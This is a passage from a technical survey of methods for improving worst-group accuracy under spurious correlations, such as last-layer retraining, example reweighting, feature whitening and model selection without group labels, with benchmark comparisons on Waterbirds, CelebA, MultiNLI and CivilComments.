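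Part of DFR's gain comes from refitting on images the network hasn't trained on. Refitting on a balanced subset of the original training data gave a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. The network had already fitted the exceptions in that subset, so their features no longer resembled those of new images from the same groups. When Kirichenko and colleagues left blond men out of the first stage on CelebA and used them only for refitting, worst-group accuracy rose to 89.0%.

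### Weighting examples by the first model's mistakes

*Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) introduced automatic feature reweighting (AFR), which weights each example by how badly the first model predicts it instead of using a balanced set. AFR trains the network to convergence on 80% of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the other 20%. The first round doesn't need to be stopped early, because a network that has memorised the exceptions in its training data still makes mistakes on new ones.

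If $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the first model gives to the correct label of a set-aside example, and $n_{y_i}$ is the number of set-aside examples with that label, the example's weight is

$$\mu_i \propto \frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\, e^{-\gamma \hat p_i}$$

AFR then refits the last layer with these fixed weights, and a penalty keeps it close to the original layer $\hat w$:

$$\min_w\; \sum_i \mu_i\, \ell\big(w^\top\phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \lVert w - \hat w \rVert_2^2$$

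With $\gamma = 4.4$, a waterbird that the model gives a 5% chance of being a waterbird gets about 63 times the weight of one it gives 99%. On Waterbirds, this value gave each of the four groups 15% to 31% of the total weight. But a fifth of the training set contains only about 11 waterbirds on land, so a few images carry much of that weight.

| Dataset | Just Train Twice, worst group | AFR, worst group | DFR, worst group |
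|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 90.4% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 72.6% | 73.4% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | 69.3% | 68.7% | 70.1% |

AFR's clearest advantage over Just Train Twice is speed. It added an average of 6% to ERM's training time, while Just Train Twice added 205%. Qiu and colleagues still used group labels to choose $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ and to decide when to stop refitting, but AFR needed few of these labels. On Waterbirds, five labelled validation images were enough to get nearly the full gain. DFR overfitted the same five images and did worse than ERM.

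On CelebA, more tuning can't balance the groups. The first model does poorly on blond men and also on a group about 14 times as large, apparently blond women, so raising $\gamma$ gives weight to both. Qiu and colleagues trained a neural network to find any weighting based on the first model's predictions and the true label that would balance the groups, but it found none. Refitting with weights based on the true groups reached 86%. Just Train Twice has the same limit because it bases its weights on the same information.

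### Choosing examples by disagreement

In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that DFR can achieve much of its gain without exact group balance. They varied the amount of worst-group data in the refitting set while keeping the set's size fixed. On average, the first quarter of the worst-group data produced 67% of the total improvement over ERM.

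Their method is selective last-layer finetuning (SELF), which adjusts the existing last layer on a small set of held-out examples. Stromberg and colleagues tested the version that selects by loss. The version that LaBonte and colleagues found best overall instead compares the fully trained network with a copy saved earlier in training. It ranks examples by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, $p$ and $q$:

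$$D(p, q) = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

If the two networks give an image a 90% and a 30% chance of being a waterbird, the divergence is 0.79. If they give 99% and 97%, it is 0.01. The formula doesn't use labels, so a developer needs to label only the selected examples, which can be as few as 20.

The next table compares ways of choosing the refitting examples. CivilComments has four groups here instead of 16, so its scores can't be compared with those above.

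| Method, worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM, no refitting | 81.9% | 67.2% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| All held-out examples, classes balanced | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF, random examples | 91.1% | 80.2% | 80.5% | 65.0% |
| SELF, highest losses | 92.6% | 83.0% | 62.7% | 72.2% |
| SELF, disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
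| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Results on Waterbirds don't distinguish these methods, because the backgrounds in its validation set are balanced and even a random sample breaks the correlation. On CivilComments, selecting by loss did badly, and selecting by disagreement did no better than random selection. Accuracy on the worst group there falls as training goes on, which contradicts the assumption behind Just Train Twice. Disagreement at least doesn't depend on which of the two networks relies more on the shortcut. The evidence for selecting by disagreement comes from CelebA and MultiNLI, where it beat random selection by 3.7 and 5.7 points, though the lead on CelebA is smaller than the variation between random runs.

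LaBonte and colleagues used group labels to tune SELF, but one of their simpler experiments used none. They trained a model on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes both times. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, but did worse on MultiNLI. Both parts of the data had the same imbalance between groups, and they could not explain why the split helped.

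### When the features are missing or noisy

When Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds without ImageNet pretraining, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The training set is probably too small for a network to learn from scratch what birds look like. On CelebA, which has 34 times as many training images, DFR reached 85.0% without pretraining.

Pretrained features alone are nearly enough for Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network that had never trained on Waterbirds and got 88.2%. A larger network, ConvNeXt Large, scored 94.0% without such training and 94.3% with it, partly because its pretraining classes included many of the same bird types. They conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of whether a method learns better features.

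Training can also make the features worse. In *Freeze then Train*, Ye, Zou and Zhang (2023) analyse a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on unlimited data. The label depends on the core features $x_1$ with some noise, and in training the spurious features $x_2$ depend on the label with noise of their own:

$$y = x_1\beta + \varepsilon_{\text{core}}, \qquad x_2 = y\gamma^\top + \varepsilon_{\text{spu}}$$

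Here $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fixed directions, and the two noise terms have standard deviations $\eta_{\text{core}}$ and $\eta_{\text{spu}}$. At test time $x_2$ is pure noise. The training loss is lowest when the core features supply a share

$$\alpha = \frac{\eta_{\text{spu}}^2}{\eta_{\text{core}}^2 + \eta_{\text{spu}}^2}$$

of the prediction. If the core noise is half the spurious noise, this share is 80%. If it is twice the spurious noise, the share is 20%. The network learns features that mix the two sources, so a refitted last layer that amplifies a weak core signal also amplifies the noise in $x_2$. When $\eta_{\text{core}} < \eta_{\text{spu}}$, the error after long training and refitting is at most $1 + \eta_{\text{core}}^2/\eta_{\text{spu}}^2$ times the best possible. When the core noise is much larger, the error can be many times the best possible.

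Ye and colleagues flipped labels to create core noise, then compared refitting the final layer of a pretrained network before and after ERM training. On Waterbirds, where the spurious noise is 5%, ERM training helped by 1.8 points with clean labels, but it was already harmful at 6% core noise and hurt by 5.5 points at 10%. The threshold was less exact on CelebA, where the spurious noise was about 6% but training still helped slightly at 10% core noise.

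Their remedy extracts some features from the pretrained network without using labels, freezes them, and trains the rest with ERM. On Waterbirds with 10% of labels wrong, this raised accuracy on the worse of the two backgrounds from 87.6% to 92.4% after refitting. But using only the features extracted without labels gave 93.1%, so at that noise level the benefit came from protecting the pretrained features rather than learning new ones.

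### Whitening the features before refitting

A linear classifier can favour a spurious feature even when the core feature is present and clean, simply because the spurious feature varies more. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, trace this to the usual penalty on squared weights. Let $\lambda_k$ be the variance of the features along their $k$th principal direction, and let $v_k$ be the weight on that direction after scaling it to variance 1. The penalty is then

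$$\lVert w \rVert_2^2 = \sum_k \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

If the background's standard deviation is five times the bird's, the penalty for the same influence on the output is 1/25 as large when that influence comes from the background. Training without an explicit penalty leads to a similar preference for the feature that varies more when a linear classifier can separate the data perfectly.

Whitening removes it by rotating the features so that they are uncorrelated and rescaling each one to variance 1. If $U$ contains the principal directions, $\Lambda$ their variances and $\bar\phi$ the average features, the whitened features are

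$$z = \Lambda^{-1/2} U^\top \big(\phi(x) - \bar\phi\big)$$

Holstege and colleagues prove a formula for the weights that retraining the final layer on balanced data produces in a simulated dataset with more noise features than examples. When the spurious feature matches the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the core feature, the formula gives a core weight of 0.97 and a spurious weight of 0.004 in the original units.

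On Waterbirds, whitening the features raised the worst-group accuracy of a refitted last layer by 13.5 points, without using group labels for training or tuning. The validation set kept the correlation between bird and background, with only 13 images of waterbirds on land, so the gain can't come from balanced validation images. Whitening also helped on CelebA but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. Scaling each feature to variance 1 without removing the correlations between features was no substitute, and on Waterbirds it did about 10 points worse than leaving the features alone.

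Adding whitening to DFR and AFR improved both methods on Waterbirds but did not significantly change their worst-group accuracy on the other two datasets. DFR's gain on Waterbirds may be partly due to the small validation groups, since 13 images from each of four groups make a balanced set of only 52.

The method assumes that the features that vary most are spurious. If the core feature varies most, whitening removes an advantage the classifier had. Whitening can also magnify directions that are mostly noise, especially when there are about as many features as examples. Holstege and colleagues reduce this second risk by adjusting the estimated variances before rescaling. The first risk depends on the dataset, and a developer without group labels can't check for it directly.

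## Choosing settings when groups are unlabelled

Almost every method described so far has settings to choose, such as the stopping time and repetition factor in Just Train Twice. In model selection, developers usually try many combinations, score each resulting model on a validation set and keep the best one. If the validation images have group labels, developers can score models by worst-group accuracy. Without group labels, they usually use average accuracy, which can undo most of the training method's gains.

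### Tuning for average accuracy

Liu and colleagues tested this in 2021 by tuning three methods both ways. None of them uses group labels for training. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
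| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, Just Train Twice lost 24 points of worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and about 40 on CelebA, and Learning from Failure lost 34 and 53. Tuned this way, all three methods did worse than the ERM networks in the same paper, which scored 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. That comparison favours ERM, though, because Liu and colleagues had tuned those networks for worst-group accuracy.

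The settings responsible are mainly those that control how closely a network fits its training data. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to a weaker penalty on large weights and more training epochs. On Waterbirds, the search covered three pairs of learning rate and penalty: 0.001 with 0.0001, 0.0001 with 0.1, and 0.00001 with 1. Just Train Twice needed the last pair, which has the strongest penalty. With a weaker penalty, both models can memorise the exceptions, which defeats the method. The first model's stopping time probably mattered less on Waterbirds, since the search covered only 40, 50 and 60 epochs and all three worked well with the strong penalty.

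Average accuracy leads to the wrong choice because the more robust model often has the lower average. On Waterbirds, a developer who saw only the averages would choose Liu and colleagues' ERM network over their best Just Train Twice model, although the ERM network was 14 points less accurate on the worst group.

### A balanced validation set is also supervision

Average accuracy is a better guide if the validation set contains many exceptions. The Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, and waterbirds on land make up 11% of its images. Average accuracy loses this advantage if the developer reweights it to match the training proportions, as Sagawa and colleagues did for their test results.

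*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports a worst-group accuracy of 89.3% on Waterbirds without any group labels, selecting models by mean validation accuracy. With group labels, the method reached 90.9%. The paper suggests that selecting by mean accuracy works when the validation data are representative of the test data. In a preliminary test on bird photographs, *Just Mix Once* (2022) also selected its model by average accuracy and came within about 5% of a Just Train Twice model tuned with group labels.

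These results depend on group labels more than they seem to. To build a validation set with equal numbers of birds on each background, someone has to know that the background matters and check it in every image. If a developer instead sets aside a random part of the training data, the shortcut will work as well in validation as in training.

Comparisons of methods can also rely on group labels to choose checkpoints. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) used worst-group accuracy to choose the final checkpoint of every method it tested, including those designed for unlabelled groups. This treats the methods equally, but a developer without group labels shouldn't expect to match the scores.

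### How few labelled examples are enough

Labelling a validation set takes less work than labelling the training set, which is 2 to 10 times larger in the four datasets that Liu and colleagues used. They also tuned Just Train Twice on smaller parts of the validation sets. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

| Share of the validation set | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| All | 86.7% | 81.1% |
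| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

On Waterbirds, 119 labelled images were enough, but accuracy fell by more than 10 points with about 60 images. On CelebA, 993 images worked as well as the full set of almost 20,000. According to the paper's caption, the drop occurs on CelebA at one twentieth of the full set, but in the reported numbers it occurs on Waterbirds. The three CelebA results are identical, which suggests that the search picked the same settings each time.

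The figure of 119 images depends on the balanced backgrounds, which mean that about 13 of the images would be waterbirds on land. A random sample of 119 images with the training proportions would contain only one or two. The CelebA result is more realistic in this respect, because blond men are rare in ordinary samples of that dataset. If blond men are as common in the validation set as in the training set, the 993 images included about eight.

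Partial labelling can help too. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) selected models by a weighted combination of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy, with the latter measured using only the minority examples that had group labels. All the methods it tested improved as more of the minority examples were labelled. When models were selected by average accuracy alone, the paper's method did better than earlier ones but worse than it did with full group labels.

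### When a minority group has two validation images

A worst-group score can be too noisy to use if the group is very small. If a model's true accuracy on a group is $p$ and the validation set has $n$ images from it, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The next table applies this to a model that is right 80% of the time. The last three rows correspond roughly to the number of waterbirds on land in one twentieth, one tenth and all of the Waterbirds validation set.

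| Images in the group | Effect of one image on the score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 points | 28 points |
| 7 | 14 points | 15 points |
| 13 | 8 points | 11 points |
| 133 | 0.8 points | 3.5 points |

Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because all the models are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult ones.

The first row describes most of the dataset versions in Delzer and Bender's comparison, where accuracy on a minority group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. They selected models by the average of the four group accuracies, so classifying one more minority image correctly raised the score by 12.5 points. In the symmetric versions, one more correct majority image raised it by about a quarter of a point.

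Trying many settings makes this worse. A poor model that classifies 40% of a minority group correctly has a 16% chance of getting both images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets both right is 97%. A good model with 80% accuracy has a 36% chance of missing at least one image, so the developer could easily reject it in favour of a poor model that got both right by luck.

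Delzer and Bender found signs of this in their own searches. When they corrected the asymmetric CelebA Blond network with P-ClArC, which removes a direction from the network's activations, validation accuracy was highest with the correction at layer 1, but test accuracy was highest with it at layer 6. On Follicles, where the smallest group had about a dozen validation images, the P-ClArC model they selected had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set. Another model, which differed only in how they calculated the direction, reached 81.1%. When they used inferred group labels to select an RR-ClArC model on the same dataset, they judged the choice about as arbitrary as picking at random.

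Selection worked better on the simple Squares images, where two examples can represent a group fairly well. Lucky scores also affected DFR and group DRO less, because these methods had few settings to search over.

Another option is to use a less noisy score. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of learning with many overlapping groups, recommends tuning for the worst group when there is plenty of validation data. It found that when there is little, tuning by the total loss was often more reliable, even for worst-group performance. But a less noisy score helps only if models that score better also tend to do better on their worst group. When a shortcut works for 98% of the validation images, models that use it will usually have a lower total loss than models that don't.

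### Selecting by the worst class

Developers always have class labels, so they can measure accuracy separately for each class and select the model whose lowest class accuracy is highest:

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{wc}}(f) = \min_{y}\; P\big(f(x) = y \mid \text{label } y\big)$$

Yang and colleagues tested this rule in their 2023 benchmark. They applied many training methods to six datasets, used different scores to decide when to stop training, and compared the results with an oracle that always picked the best worst-group accuracy. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost relative to the oracle. CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR contain chest X-rays, and MIMICNotes contains clinical notes.

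| Dataset | Imbalanced classes | Selected by worst class | Selected by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CheXpert | Yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | No | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Mean | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Selecting the model with the highest mean class accuracy lost 2.7 points on average, as did selecting the one with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes. BAM uses a rule similar to the second to stop training without group labels. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) also selects by worst-class accuracy when group labels are missing.

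The advantage of worst-class selection over selection by overall accuracy comes almost entirely from datasets with imbalanced classes. Worst-class selection was better by 19 points on average on the four imbalanced datasets, compared with 2 points on the other two. It made almost no difference on MetaShift, which has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance.

The accuracy on a class is an average over its groups, weighted by their size:

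$$\text{Acc}(y) = \sum_a P(a \mid y)\, \text{Acc}(y, a)$$

Blond men make up 0.9% of the CelebA training set but about 5.7% of the blond people in it, so they count over six times as much towards accuracy on blond people as towards overall accuracy. Accuracy on the two blond groups also tends to improve together. ERM did worst on these two groups in Liu and colleagues' tests, although it still classified 89.1% of blond women correctly. A model that predicts "blond" more often will do better on both, even if it relies on gender as much as before.

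Selecting by worst-class accuracy should fail when every class contains a minority group on which the model does equally badly. Suppose a dataset of bird images has two equally common classes, and the background matches the label in 95% of each. A model that uses only the background scores 95% on both classes and 0% on the minority groups. A model that uses only the bird, and recognises 90% of birds on either background, scores 90% on every class and group. Worst-class accuracy and overall accuracy are both 5 points higher for the first model, so selecting by either would choose it.

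Delzer and Bender's symmetric datasets have this structure. Their uncorrected network for Squares had a validation accuracy of 97.5%. The two classes were the same size, so its accuracy on each must have been at least 95%, but its test accuracy on the worst group was only 1.8%. The rule can also miss a small group with low accuracy in a class with high overall accuracy, because another class then determines the score.

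Yang and colleagues found that validating with worst-class instead of worst-group accuracy lowered performance by less than 2 points on average across the benchmark's methods. Some methods may depend more heavily on group labels. Just Train Twice, selected by worst-class accuracy, reached only 48.3% on CelebA's worst group, compared with the 81.1% that Liu and colleagues reported. The benchmark's different set-up could account for part of that difference.

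### Building a substitute for group labels

A developer can guess the groups in the validation set instead of relying on classes. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, do this with a deliberately limited model. They first train a network by self-supervised learning, which uses images without labels. The network learns, for example, to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same photograph. They then freeze the network and train a linear classifier on its representations to predict the ordinary labels. A classifier this simple tends to rely on the shortcut, so its predictions can stand in for the spurious attribute.

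If $\hat{y}_b(x)$ is this biased prediction, they divide the validation set into cells according to the true label and the biased prediction:

$$S_{y,b} = \{(x_i, y_i) : y_i = y,\; \hat{y}_b(x_i) = b\}$$

With two kinds of birds there are four cells. The cell with the label "waterbird" and the biased prediction "landbird" should contain mainly waterbirds on land. For a new model $f$, the validation score is the mean accuracy over the $K^2$ cells, where $K$ is the number of classes:

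$$\text{Score}(f) = \frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,b} \frac{1}{|S_{y,b}|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S_{y,b}} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i) = y_i\big]$$

For tasks with few classes, including Waterbirds and CelebA, they use the lowest cell accuracy instead of the mean.

The method also uses the biased predictions to train the final model. For each image, it adds $\eta \log \hat{p}(y \mid \hat{y}_b(x))$ to the network's output for class $y$, where $\hat{p}$ is estimated from the training set and $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose 95% of the images that the biased classifier calls "landbird" really are landbirds. With $\eta = 1$, the method adds −0.05 to the "landbird" output and −3.0 to the "waterbird" output for these images. The network therefore has to find strong evidence in the rest of the image to classify a waterbird on land correctly during training. The method leaves out this term at test time.

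This method, called uLA, reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA without any group labels. Just Train Twice, which used group-labelled validation images, did about as well on Waterbirds and 5 points worse on CelebA, although uLA's CelebA result varied by 3.7 points between runs. A related method that used group labels for validation reached 90.5% and 88.1%. For Waterbirds, Tsirigotis and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet instead of running self-supervised learning on the dataset.

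They also tested the validation score separately from the training method. On a version of Corrupted CIFAR-10 in which 1% of the images break the spurious correlation, they trained models with many settings and compared each model's validation score with its test accuracy averaged over groups. The correlation between the two was 0.82 when the biased classifier used self-supervised representations and 0.69 when it came from ordinary supervised training. The confidence intervals overlap slightly, but a difference is plausible because a supervised network can fit all of its training set, including the exceptions. If its predictions then mostly match the true labels, the cells no longer separate the groups, and the score becomes similar to ordinary validation accuracy.

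Other methods guess the validation groups differently. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) clusters the training images by their visual features and uses the same clusters to divide the validation set. Garg and colleagues tune their classification tree using worst-group accuracy on inferred groups.

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, caption images with a pretrained model and treat each noun or adjective in the captions, such as "beach", "pond" or "forest", as a possible spurious attribute. For the validation score, they compute the accuracy on the images that share each word, then average these accuracies. In training, their method divides each class by the attributes the classifier seems to rely on, then balances the parts.

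They also ran the same method with true group labels for validation. Using the substitute score instead lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.1% to 87.3% on Waterbirds and from 87.4% to 81.2% on CelebA. The small loss on Waterbirds may again be partly due to its balanced validation set. The score doesn't separate images by class. In a validation set with the training proportions, most images with the word "forest" would show landbirds, so a model that relied on the forest would do well on them.

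All these substitutes need some exceptions in the validation set. Tsirigotis and colleagues tested what happens without any, using photographs of coloured objects held by a robot arm. The task was to name the shape, and half of the shape-colour combinations appeared only in the test set. uLA reached 80.5% accuracy averaged over all combinations, compared with 47.7% for ERM and 48.9% for Just Train Twice. But a version trained with the true colours did much better, so the biased classifier had not captured colour well. Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute uLA's gain over ERM to the self-supervised pretraining.

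## How the gains compare with ordinary training across benchmarks

Researchers who introduce a method usually also choose the ERM baseline they compare it with. When other researchers gave ERM and the competing methods the same tuning budget, many of the reported gains shrank and some disappeared.

### Twenty algorithms with the same tuning budget

The broadest comparison is SubpopBench, the 2023 benchmark in which Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and trained over 10,000 models. The datasets include photographs, online comments, clinical notes and chest X-rays. The algorithms include ERM, methods designed for hidden groups, data augmentation and several techniques for rare classes. For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried 16 random combinations of settings, kept the one that did best in validation, and used it to train again with three random seeds.

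The table gives worst-group accuracy in their hardest test, which used no group labels for training or validation. They selected models by worst-class accuracy, and methods that normally need group labels treated each class as a group. NICO++ contains photographs of 60 classes in six kinds of surroundings, and some combinations of class and surroundings don't appear in training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI | CheXpert | NICO++ | Mean of all 12 |
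|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 63.2% | 66.4% | 41.7% | 35.0% | 59.9% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 48.3% | 51.0% | 65.1% | 60.4% | 30.6% | 60.1% |
| Learning from Failure | 75.0% | 53.0% | 42.2% | 57.3% | 13.7% | 28.8% | 52.9% |
| Class resampling | 70.0% | 74.1% | 61.0% | 66.8% | 74.3% | 30.6% | 64.3% |
| Group DRO, over classes | 73.1% | 68.3% | 61.5% | 64.1% | 74.7% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
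| Classifier retraining | 76.3% | 69.6% | 67.8% | 65.4% | 74.6% | 33.3% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 64.4% | 63.8% | 75.8% | 38.0% | 66.2% |

Class resampling draws examples so that every class is equally common in the training batches. Classifier retraining fits a network by ordinary training (ERM), then refits only its last layer on class-balanced samples.

Just Train Twice was 0.2 points ahead of ERM on average. It scored higher on seven datasets and lower on five, and its only large lead was on CheXpert, where it scored 60.4% and ERM 41.7%. Without that dataset, it would have averaged 1.5 points less than ERM. On CelebA, where Liu and colleagues had reported a gain of 34 points, it scored 48.3% and ERM 57.6%. Giving both methods 16 random trials may favour ERM slightly, because Just Train Twice has two more settings to choose and the trials cover less of its range.

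DFR's average lead of 6.3 points over ERM comes from four datasets: CheXpert, Waterbirds, CelebA and the chest X-ray collection CXRMultisite. On the other eight, it averaged 0.6 points less than ERM. On Waterbirds, it scored 13 points higher than classifier retraining, a very similar method. DFR normally refits on validation images, and the Waterbirds validation set has balanced backgrounds, so this score probably benefits from group information even though the method used no group labels.

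### When refitting the classifier stops helping

Yang and colleagues trained the features and the final classifier separately to find out which part of a network causes the errors. They trained each part with ordinary sampling, balanced sampling, or weights inversely proportional to group size. They averaged the results over the datasets with the same main type of shift. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM.

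| Main type of shift | Balanced training of the features | Balanced training of the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Attributes missing from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The first row is consistent with the evidence from DFR that refitting can correct a classifier that underweights usable core features. In the last row, neither kind of balancing helped, because the training set has no examples of the missing attributes to rebalance.

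Yang and colleagues conclude from the third row that ERM features are not always good enough, but a gain of only 1.1 points is thin evidence for this. Izmailov and colleagues, who defended ERM features, also found differences of one or two points between training methods after refitting.

### Simple balancing as a competitor

The 2021 paper *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* compared Just Train Twice and group DRO with resampling and subsampling, two simple ways to balance classes or groups. Subsampling deletes examples until the classes or groups are the same size. Each method was run five times with each of 50 random combinations of settings, and had a validation set with group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy and the typical time for one pass through the data.

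| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 74 |
| Class resampling | No | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 39 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9% | 82.4% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% | 19 |
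| Group resampling | Yes | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 33 |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 5 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 39 |

Class resampling beat Just Train Twice by 2.1 points on average and took about half as long per epoch. But among the methods that train without group labels, the only statistically significant difference was that class subsampling did poorly on CivilComments.

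The next table shows how many points Just Train Twice gained over ERM in three comparisons. The first two used group labels for validation, but SubpopBench did not. The CivilComments figures also come from versions of the dataset with different groups.

| Dataset | Liu and colleagues | *Simple data balancing* | SubpopBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | +14.1 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| CelebA | +33.9 | −4.1 | −9.3 |
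| MultiNLI | +4.7 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| CivilComments | +11.9 | +6.5 | −12.2 |
| Mean | +16.2 | +0.6 | −5.2 |

The gain shrinks between the first two columns mostly because the baseline is better. On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice scored about the same in both studies, while ERM rose from 72.6% to 85.5%. But the stronger ERM networks were selected using group labels, and selecting them by average validation accuracy instead lowered their worst-group accuracy by a mean of 15.6 points.

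Group DRO beat balancing by 8.4 points on MultiNLI. Negation words appear in only 7% of the sentence pairs, so a network has to learn other features anyway. The 2021 paper conjectures that full balancing corrects more than such a mild shortcut requires. Subsampling discards most of the data, and resampling has a similar effect when training stops after a few epochs. Group DRO can instead raise a group's weight only as much as that group's loss calls for.

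### Details that change the effect of balancing

LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested class balancing without careful early stopping by fine-tuning pretrained networks until the training loss was close to zero. On CelebA and CivilComments, resampling raised worst-group accuracy at first, but accuracy then collapsed to about the level reached without balancing. Giving the rarer class more weight in the loss had the same effect.

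They attribute the collapse to overfitting. CelebA has 5.7 times as many dark-haired people as blond ones, so class-balanced batches repeat each blond man 5.7 times as often as each dark-haired person. Over a long training run, the network memorises these few men. The collapse also explains why worst-group accuracy fell during training in the 2023 experiments by LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar, which used class resampling.

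The effect of class subsampling depends on which class contains the small groups. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and cutting them to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds pictured on water, which lowers worst-group accuracy. In CelebA, the small group, blond men, is in the smaller class, so all 1,387 of them remain and their share of the data rises from 0.9% to 2.9%.

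LaBonte and colleagues also combined the two procedures, first deleting part of the larger class and then resampling what remained. The combination gave the best results on Waterbirds (81.1%, with a ratio of two to one before resampling) and CivilComments (77.6%, with three to one). On CelebA, plain subsampling was best, at 74.1%.

Balanced classes still leave differences between groups. For each group, LaBonte and colleagues calculated the covariance matrix of the network's features, which describes how the features vary together. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the variance in the direction of greatest spread. They compared the minority and majority groups within each class $y$:

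$$\rho(y) = \frac{\lambda_1(\text{minority group of } y)}{\lambda_1(\text{majority group of } y)}$$

Apart from one run on CelebA, this ratio was always at least 1, so the minority groups were at least as spread out as the majority groups. The class with the highest ratio usually also had the largest accuracy gap between its groups. This is only a correlation, but it suggests one reason why equal class sizes don't lead to equal accuracy.

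Exact balance between groups isn't always necessary, either. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, analysed a linear classifier with one core and one spurious feature, both normally distributed. Let $m_c$ and $m_s$ measure how clearly each feature separates its two values, $\tau$ the classifier's relative reliance on the spurious feature, and $b$ its bias towards one label. With labels $y = \pm 1$, a group's accuracy is

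$$\text{Acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m_c + s\,\tau m_s + y\,b}{\sqrt{m_c + \tau^2 m_s}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $s$ is +1 if the spurious feature agrees with the label and −1 if it doesn't. Balanced data lead to $\tau = b = 0$, so with $m_c = m_s = 2$ every group has an accuracy of $\Phi(\sqrt{2})$, or 92.1%. Pan and colleagues calculated the average group accuracy for 117,649 different training mixes, and a tenth of them reached at least 91.8%. They also found many unbalanced versions of Waterbirds that did as well as the balanced one.

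But an average over groups understates how much accuracy the worst group loses. If the two labels are equally common and the spurious feature agrees with the label in 64% of the training data, the formula gives an average accuracy of 91.8%, but only 89.8% for the groups where feature and label disagree. With 95% agreement, as in Waterbirds, accuracy on those groups falls to 71%. So a developer who can't collect fully balanced data can tolerate a mild imbalance, but not one as strong as in the usual benchmarks.

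### Better ordinary training

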